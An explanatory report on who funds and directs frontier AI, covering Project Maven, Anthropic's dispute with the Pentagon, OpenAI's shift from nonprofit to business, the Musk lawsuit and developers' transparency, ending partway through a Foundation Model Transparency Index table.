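| Public money | Company money at about the same time |
|---|---|
| US government, unclassified AI research, 2015: $1.1 billion | Alphabet (Google's parent), research in all fields, 2015: $12.3 billion |
| DARPA's AI Next, from 2018: about $400 million a year | DeepMind, staff costs, 2018: about $500 million |
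| Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023: about €60 million a year | DeepMind, staff costs, 2016: about $138 million |
| Chinese government, AI research, 2018: probably a few billion dollars | Baidu, research in all fields, 2018: about $2.3 billion |

The totals for Alphabet and Baidu include much besides AI, so the gap in AI spending was smaller than the gap in the table. In 2015 the US government probably spent more on AI than any single laboratory. But it divided the money among many grants, while Google could put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into DeepMind alone.

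### Project Maven

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That April the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor, and most of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018.

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Kelleher wrote that dozens resigned in protest, though Gizmodo, which broke the news, had counted about a dozen. Google argued that its software only flagged images for people to review, but the protesters feared it would help choose targets.

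In June Google announced it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles. It promised not to use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*. It also ruled out surveillance that violated accepted norms, according to Digital Trends. But Pichai said in the same announcement that Google would continue to work with the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

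Google's employees ended the company's participation in Maven, but the project continued. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and the project expanded from labelling video to providing a digital map on which commanders plan and direct operations. By March 2026 every American regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, had decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding.

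Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Explaining the change that day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it, according to Computer Weekly. Hassabis and the other founders of DeepMind had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014.

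Ten months later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI service that initially ran on Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the service as intended for tasks such as research and writing documents. The 2018 pledge would have allowed this kind of office work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than 0.3% of what private investors put into American AI that year, which is too little to determine what the companies research. But the government can also put pressure on suppliers in other ways, and it did so with Anthropic.

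The American government's use of Anthropic's model Claude is unusually well documented because it became the subject of a court case. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

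In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was written before AI made new uses possible.

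Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

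Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had ignored the limits of one of the statutes. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under the other statute. As ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.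 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

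Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also punish the one it rejected. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious concern if the armed forces cannot replace the product quickly. It is less serious here because the two prohibitions had been in the terms from the start and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

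The effect of a promise to allow all lawful uses also depends on what the law forbids. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it. The government was therefore using its power as a customer to remove a restriction on the use of AI that no statute would have replaced.

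### Drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also has its own AI projects. Breaking Defense (2026) describes several that the Pentagon announced in January, including Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways to fight with and against AI, and Agent Network, which is meant to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to attacking targets. These projects apply AI and don't require the Pentagon to train a frontier model.

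The Pentagon is seeking much larger sums for drones. It requested $54.6 billion in the 2027 budget for its autonomous warfare group, which had started with $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief. The request is larger than the one for the entire Marine Corps. Congress may not appropriate the full amount, though, and the money would pay for a military force, of which AI software is one part.

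Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that a new Autonomous Warfare Command would bring together the services' scattered drone work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, dated 30 November, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, so it would mainly buy and use AI.

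### State laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has about 44,000 processors suited to AI and mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The laboratories train some scientific models, but for general-purpose AI they have turned to companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. That November Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the laboratories' computers and data with AI for scientific research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to take part.

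China came closer to building a frontier model in a state-backed laboratory. The science ministry and the city of Beijing supported the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The count exaggerates the model's power, because it used only some of its parameters at a time. The project's more lasting contribution was probably the people who worked on it. Tang Jie, who led it, helped found the company now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, another member of the project, founded Moonshot.

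China's national and local governments now mostly support companies. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to be spent over several years. Private investors put about one and a half times as much into Chinese AI in 2025 alone. Local governments also invest in developers and subsidise computing and electricity. However, state backing has not determined which developers lead. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that attracted the most attention in 2025, had funded its growth with a hedge fund's profits.

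### Is a secret government project ahead?

A government could hide a better method for training AI, but it would have much more trouble hiding the computers needed to turn that method into a frontier model. Some people suspect that the most advanced AI is already in a secret government laboratory, and governments have been secretly ahead before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects internet traffic, several years before academics did, and the agency kept this quiet until 1997. That discovery needed only a few clever people working with pencil and paper, not a large number of computers.

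A cluster of 100,000 leading AI chips costs about $3 billion for the chips alone. The United States could fund one secretly, since it spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence and publishes little more than the totals. Hiding the chips would be harder because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, five American technology companies owned most of the world's AI compute. To own as much compute as OpenAI used, a government would have needed a third to a half of the rest, which also included the chips of Chinese companies and smaller cloud providers. A project without customers to serve could manage with less. The government could also rent compute from the five companies, but their staff would then have to keep the secret.

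Such a cluster would draw about 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 120,000 American homes. It would need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A large military base might disguise it, but the electricity company would know about it.

The project would also need researchers, and few people have trained a frontier model. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A lack of publications is weaker evidence today because companies also publish less. But colleagues would notice if dozens of well-known researchers left the leading developers without joining another company, and no such departure is publicly known.

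The American government's purchases are the best available evidence on whether it has a better model of its own. An agency with such a model would have little reason to threaten to force Anthropic to supply one, or to tell the company's executives, as Hegseth did, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Judge Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic in sensitive areas on a newer model, Mythos. An intelligence agency could conceivably hide a better model from the rest of the government, but it would have to let the Pentagon go through a damaging public dispute over a model it knew to be weaker.

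The older evidence is weaker. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and inferred that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, but their survey of public sources could hardly have found a secret project. The White House committee's 2016 report is a little more informative. In it, the committee asked companies to keep the government updated on their progress, including whether major milestones were likely soon, which suggests that officials expected companies to reach those milestones first.

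Classified AI work exists. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, is one example, and agencies presumably adapt other commercial models to secret data. Nothing in the public record suggests that the American government has a model more advanced than the companies' own.

The evidence is less certain for China, where budgets and purchases are harder to examine. A secret Chinese project would have to compete with Chinese developers for scarce advanced chips, unless the state took chips from them. The available purchasing records suggest that the Chinese military, too, is mainly a customer. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

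## What are the developers trying to achieve?

Governments mostly buy frontier AI instead of building it, so a few companies largely decide what it is for. Critics often assume that these companies want money and talk about benefiting humanity to hide it. Testing this requires separate evidence of what the companies say they want, where their money comes from, and what the people in charge personally want. A mission statement is weak evidence because a company writes it partly to attract staff, donors and customers. Accounts and share registers show who gains from a decision, but not whether that was the reason for it. Private emails, diaries and sworn testimony are the best evidence of personal motives, but outsiders rarely see them.

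### The stated missions

In a February 2016 lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), Demis Hassabis said DeepMind's mission was to "fundamentally solve intelligence" and then use it to "solve everything else". In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". Neither description covers who would choose the questions or own the answers.

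Facebook set up its AI laboratory to understand intelligence and build intelligent machines through open research "for the benefit of all", according to its own account of the laboratory's first five years. The company also used the results to translate posts and detect objectionable content. *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018) quotes a more commercial reason from the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. He had refused for five years to create a research laboratory, until it became clear that AI "would be critical to the long-term future of Facebook". The two reasons are compatible, since a company can pay for open science and still expect to profit from it.

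OpenAI went furthest in renouncing profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. Conn (2015) reprinted the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, OpenAI hopes to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible".

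In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that states its mission as making sure that everyone gains from AGI, which OpenAI defined as AI systems that act with great independence and do better than people at most work of economic value. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. But it also feared a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to later agreements, and would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough.

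The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the company's newer principles leave out the promise to stop competing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further, but this commitment is much vaguer than the Charter's promise. The news site The Decoder points out that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under the principle of adaptability.

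Anthropic is building a technology it considers potentially catastrophic, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why it does so anyway. More computation has reliably made models more capable, so AI may match people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade. Nobody knows how to make such systems behave well reliably. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods work only on large ones. Safety researchers therefore need frontier models to study, which requires an organisation that can work with such models and still put safety first.

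*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, calls the company's decision to build advanced AI "a calculated bet". The bet depends on the assumption that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part. The document also calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

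The bet looks much worse if Anthropic makes powerful AI arrive sooner, for instance by giving its rivals a reason to hurry. The company acknowledged this danger in 2023, but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The argument that safety researchers must build their own models has also weakened since then, because outsiders can now download and study very capable open-weight models, though they still cannot study the most advanced systems that way.

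Many other developers say they want to build AGI. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* lists nine companies, including Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic is on the list, although Aguirre notes that Amodei dislikes the term and had not explicitly said he wanted to build AGI. None of the statements Aguirre quotes mentions profit, and similarly, only three of the 72 projects in GCRI's 2020 survey named it as a goal.

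### What pays for the research

In the 2010s, companies made money from AI mainly by improving their existing businesses. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) lists online advertising among the technology's uses, along with self-driving cars and facial recognition. Advertising brought in about 90% of Google's revenue in 2015 and more than 98% of Facebook's in 2018. Both companies used machine learning to predict which advertisements people would click and to choose which search results or posts to show them. Because advertisers often pay by the click, slightly better predictions are worth a lot of money across billions of page views. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rented out computers, and AI developers needed more of them every year.

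DeepMind, by contrast, lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to BNN Bloomberg, and £477 million in 2019. Google covered these losses and in 2019 waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan, as Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*.

Google's funding of DeepMind was less generous than it looks. DeepMind lost about $572 million in 2018, when Google's advertising revenue was about $116 billion. If DeepMind's research had raised that revenue by half a percent at no extra cost, it would have paid for itself. DeepMind did help Google's other businesses. Hassabis's 2019 article mentions work on recommending apps in Google's Play Store, extending the battery life of Android phones and cutting the energy use of data centres. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributes DeepMind's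 rising revenue largely to research and development for its owner. But what one part of a company charges another is a poor measure of what the work was worth.

DeepMind's leaders did not want Google to have sole control of their technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for more independence before Google ended the talks. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that the merger would speed up progress. Google DeepMind now describes its work as creating "research breakthroughs and transformative products".

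Since ChatGPT's release, AI has become a large business of its own. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion by July 2026. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November. OpenAI reportedly spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, when it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

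In his 2026 principles, Altman attributes OpenAI's "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity. An ordinary business could do the same if it expected a very large market later. Investors evidently expect one, since they valued OpenAI at $852 billion (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

### How OpenAI became a business

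As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders and could not pay out profits. In 2015 Musk, Altman, Amazon's cloud division and others pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy director and later a founder of Anthropic, still described it as "a non-profit artificial intelligence research company" in written testimony to Congress.

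Eleven months later, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

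OpenAI said at the time that it was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products. It launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models, in June 2020. By 2023, Microsoft had committed a total of about $13 billion to OpenAI.

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive and fired Altman for not being consistently candid with it. The board could not make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Many of them had a financial reason to want him back, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some also thought the board had explained itself badly.

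In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors and received 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest.

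The restructuring removed the cap. Under it, the nonprofit would have received nearly all the gains if OpenAI had become extremely profitable, but now most of them will go to shareholders. OpenAI wanted investors in 2019 because it needed compute, but by 2025 the investors could also influence the terms. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

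The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings also changed, as year-by-year comparisons by Fortune (2026) and Willison show. In the 2018 filing, OpenAI dropped a promise to share its plans and capabilities openly. In 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit arm, the statement still included a phrase about having no need to generate a financial return. By 2024, OpenAI had cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

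### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of betraying the nonprofit to enrich themselves. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Ruwitch (2026). He also asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors did not decide whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises. The court also did not decide whether OpenAI had been right to become a business. Semafor noted that the outcome cleared the way for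 OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

The evidence reveals more about the founders' aims than the verdict does. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". So the founders were already less committed to openness in private than their announcement suggested.

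By 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed far more money but disagreed about who should be in charge. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of a proposed for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman replied that they shared Musk's fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. After leaving the board, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", which makes it hard to believe that he objected to large-scale fundraising itself.

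Some of the evidence was about personal wealth. Brockman's private notes from 2017 include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial, he put the value of his stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, AP reported. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so direct financial gain is a weaker explanation for him, though he has invested in companies that do business with it. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

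Both sides' lawyers chose the emails that helped them, and the witnesses had a lot at stake. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor of xAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. But the emails date from years before the lawsuit, and they show that some founders worried about who would control AGI and that at least one of them also thought about getting rich.

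### What researchers value in their papers

The founders are a small group, and thousands of other people do the research. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the reasons researchers give for their work. It covers the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper (more than 3,500 sentences) and marked every quality that the text presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, tested it on ten papers and added new values as they found them. After merging near-synonyms, they had 59 values. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a social need and how much it discussed possible harm.

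| What the paper mentions or does | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions any social need | 32% |
| Gives at least some justification of the link to that need | 15% |
| Mentions any possible harm | 2% |

Pairs of researchers read 40% of the papers independently and agreed on the values 87% of the time. Two readers will often agree by chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which counts as moderate. Small differences in the table may therefore mean little, but the gap between 96% and 2% is far too large to be a reading error.

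Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the field's values favour those who already have power. For example, of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. Others treated efficiency as a way to build something larger, which helps organisations with many computers. This interpretation is plausible, but the counts alone do not prove it.

Among the most-cited papers, the share with a company author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Choosing papers by citations may exaggerate the influence of companies. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that company papers receive significantly more citations than academic ones, so a list of the most-cited papers will contain more of them than a random sample would.

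A conference paper is also a poor guide to what its authors care about, because they write it to satisfy reviewers. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement on each paper's broader impact. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined 91 papers from that year about attacks on machine learning systems. Of the 88 with a statement, 45 discussed possible harm to society. Harm is a natural subject in security research, so the share might have been lower in other fields. Still, the result suggests that researchers had often left harm out of their papers because nobody had asked them to discuss it.

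Reviewers continue to reward performance. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that even papers in the conferences' application tracks tend to rely only on standard tests, which cannot show that a system helps anyone. Birhane and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence of what earns researchers recognition, but not of what company leaders want.

### Profit or fear of a rival?

The simplest explanation of the companies' conduct is that they want profit. Many people in the industry prefer the explanation that each developer hurries because it fears what will happen if a rival gets to AGI first. Either motive would lead to fast releases, enormous spending on compute and secrecy about methods, so this behavior doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 doesn't show it either, because the income also pays for computers that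 help the company stay ahead.

Fear of a rival can be a fear of losing money. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the next month. Scott was worried about Microsoft's ability to compete, which is a commercial concern. Fear of a rival is a separate motive from profit only if it is about who will control AGI or how carefully they will build it.

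DeepMind's work on the Play Store is better explained by profit than by fear of a rival. Better app recommendations raise Google's income but do little to bring AGI closer or keep it out of the wrong hands. DeepMind's researchers may have done the work only to keep Google's support, but even then, Google's interest in profit determined how they spent their time.

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, as one would expect if they feared a rival but not if they wanted profit. Musk and the other donors gave money that could never earn them a return, and Altman explained why in an email in May 2015. The charitable form probably also helped to attract researchers who would not have joined another company, but founders who mainly wanted profit could have offered those researchers shares.

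Anthropic's first model is a less certain case. The company trained Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic says it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. A company interested only in profit would have had a strong reason to release first. But the explanation is Anthropic's own, and the model may not have been ready to sell.

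Fear of a rival is a better explanation than profit for why people started OpenAI, but profit better explains what its owners and investors have wanted since. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it would be a clearer test of motive, but OpenAI has not yet stopped competing with anyone. A company that feared a reckless winner might give up its position to help a careful competitor, while a company that wanted only profit never would.

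Regulators need to know which motive is stronger. A large enough fine can deter a company that wants profit. If a company's leaders believe that a rival would use AGI to dominate or destroy everyone else, hardly any fine will seem large enough to stop them. But those leaders may welcome a rule that slows down all developers at once.

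## How much can outsiders see of the work?

Outsiders could judge a developer's conduct without settling its motives if they could see enough of its work. A developer could disclose at least seven things:

- its methods, including the design of the model and the code
- the data it trained the model on
- the compute it used
- test results, especially from tests of dangerous abilities
- incidents in which a model did something nobody had authorised
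- plans for future training runs and releases
- the existence and abilities of models it has not released

A company could disclose its work to everyone, to a few chosen researchers, or only to a regulator. Publication lets anyone check a claim, including critics the company would not have chosen. A regulator can examine trade secrets, but the public then has to trust the regulator. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several AI developers, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The American government, for instance, has refused to release information on its framework for testing new models, according to The Information.

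### Why companies published in the 2010s

Most university AI researchers posted their papers on a free website before any journal had accepted them. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged to boycott a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because it would charge its readers.

Companies that wanted to hire academic researchers had to let them publish. LeCun has said he made open research a condition of joining Facebook. Apple kept its work secret and reportedly struggled to recruit academics, until it announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish too.

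Companies also gave away software. Google released TensorFlow, its toolkit for building and training neural networks, in November 2015, and Facebook released a rival, PyTorch, in early 2017. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists the commercial benefits. Outside programmers find faults and suggest improvements for free, and new employees arrive already knowing the tools. A company can also sell something that goes with the free product, as Google sells computing time to TensorFlow users.

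A free model can influence other people's research. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS conference papers that used or studied it rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

These were good reasons to publish while AI mainly supported other businesses. They became weaker once the models themselves were worth billions of dollars.

### What the companies kept back

The first public version of TensorFlow ran on only one computer, and Google did not release the version for many computers until the following April. Sharing was also uneven outside the big companies. In GCRI's 2020 survey, only 33 of 72 AGI projects had open-source code.

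Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology examined 400 papers from two leading AI conferences held between 2013 and 2016. About 6% shared code, and about a third shared test data. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth put the share of AI papers with code at 15% in their *State of AI Report 2020*. The share was much higher at NeurIPS, a top conference, where it rose from about half of accepted papers in 2018 to almost three quarters in 2019, when the organisers began to expect authors to share code.

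These figures differ mainly because they cover different sets of papers. Even the highest is a generous measure of openness, since the linked code may not work, and others may not have the data to run it on.

A 2020 dispute in *Nature* concerned whether outsiders could check an AI result without the code. In January, researchers at Google Health reported that their AI system read breast-screening X-rays better than radiologists, missing fewer cancers and raising fewer false alarms in both British and American data. In October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains of Toronto's Princess Margaret Cancer Centre and a large group of colleagues replied that nobody could verify this. The paper described the system in words but left out its code and many of its training settings.

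Google's researchers then published more of the settings but not the code. They argued that most of the code was written for Google's internal computers and would be little use to anyone else. They also lacked permission to share the American X-rays, and they worried that people would misuse a medical device no regulator had approved. Patient privacy is a good reason to withhold X-rays, but it doesn't explain why outsiders could not test the finished system on X-rays of their own.

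### How the leading developers closed

OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth that size. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

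By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay could not have kept the technology from anyone with that much to spend. But it gave researchers several months to study how to detect machine-written text. The lack of misuse also doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to be careful.

With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI still published the model's size and the mixture of data but kept the weights. It sold access instead.

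Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru later that year was about criticism rather than trade secrets. Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and University of Washington academics on the dangers of large language models. They discussed the energy training uses, the prejudices in text from the web, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and said she would arrange to leave if she didn't get one. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

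Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that its authors had not allowed the required two weeks for review. These criticisms could be fair, but conferences have their own reviewers to judge whether a paper cites enough work. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology negatively. The paper, which had academic co-authors whom Google could not stop from publishing, came out in March 2021.

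In March 2023 OpenAI published a report of about 100 pages on GPT-4. It covered test results and risks at length but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later.

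The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had also begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Staff also found it harder to publish anything that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, according to the report. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now.

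### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored how open developers are about their foundation models, which are large general models that people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model, with one point for every yes. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and compute. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 concern its use after release.

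Some companies write a report answering the questions. For the rest, researchers search public documents for the answers. Two researchers score each answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 answers. Companies can then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points that year. A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, but it could still have behaved badly. A company can earn some points by saying it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

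The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Only six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
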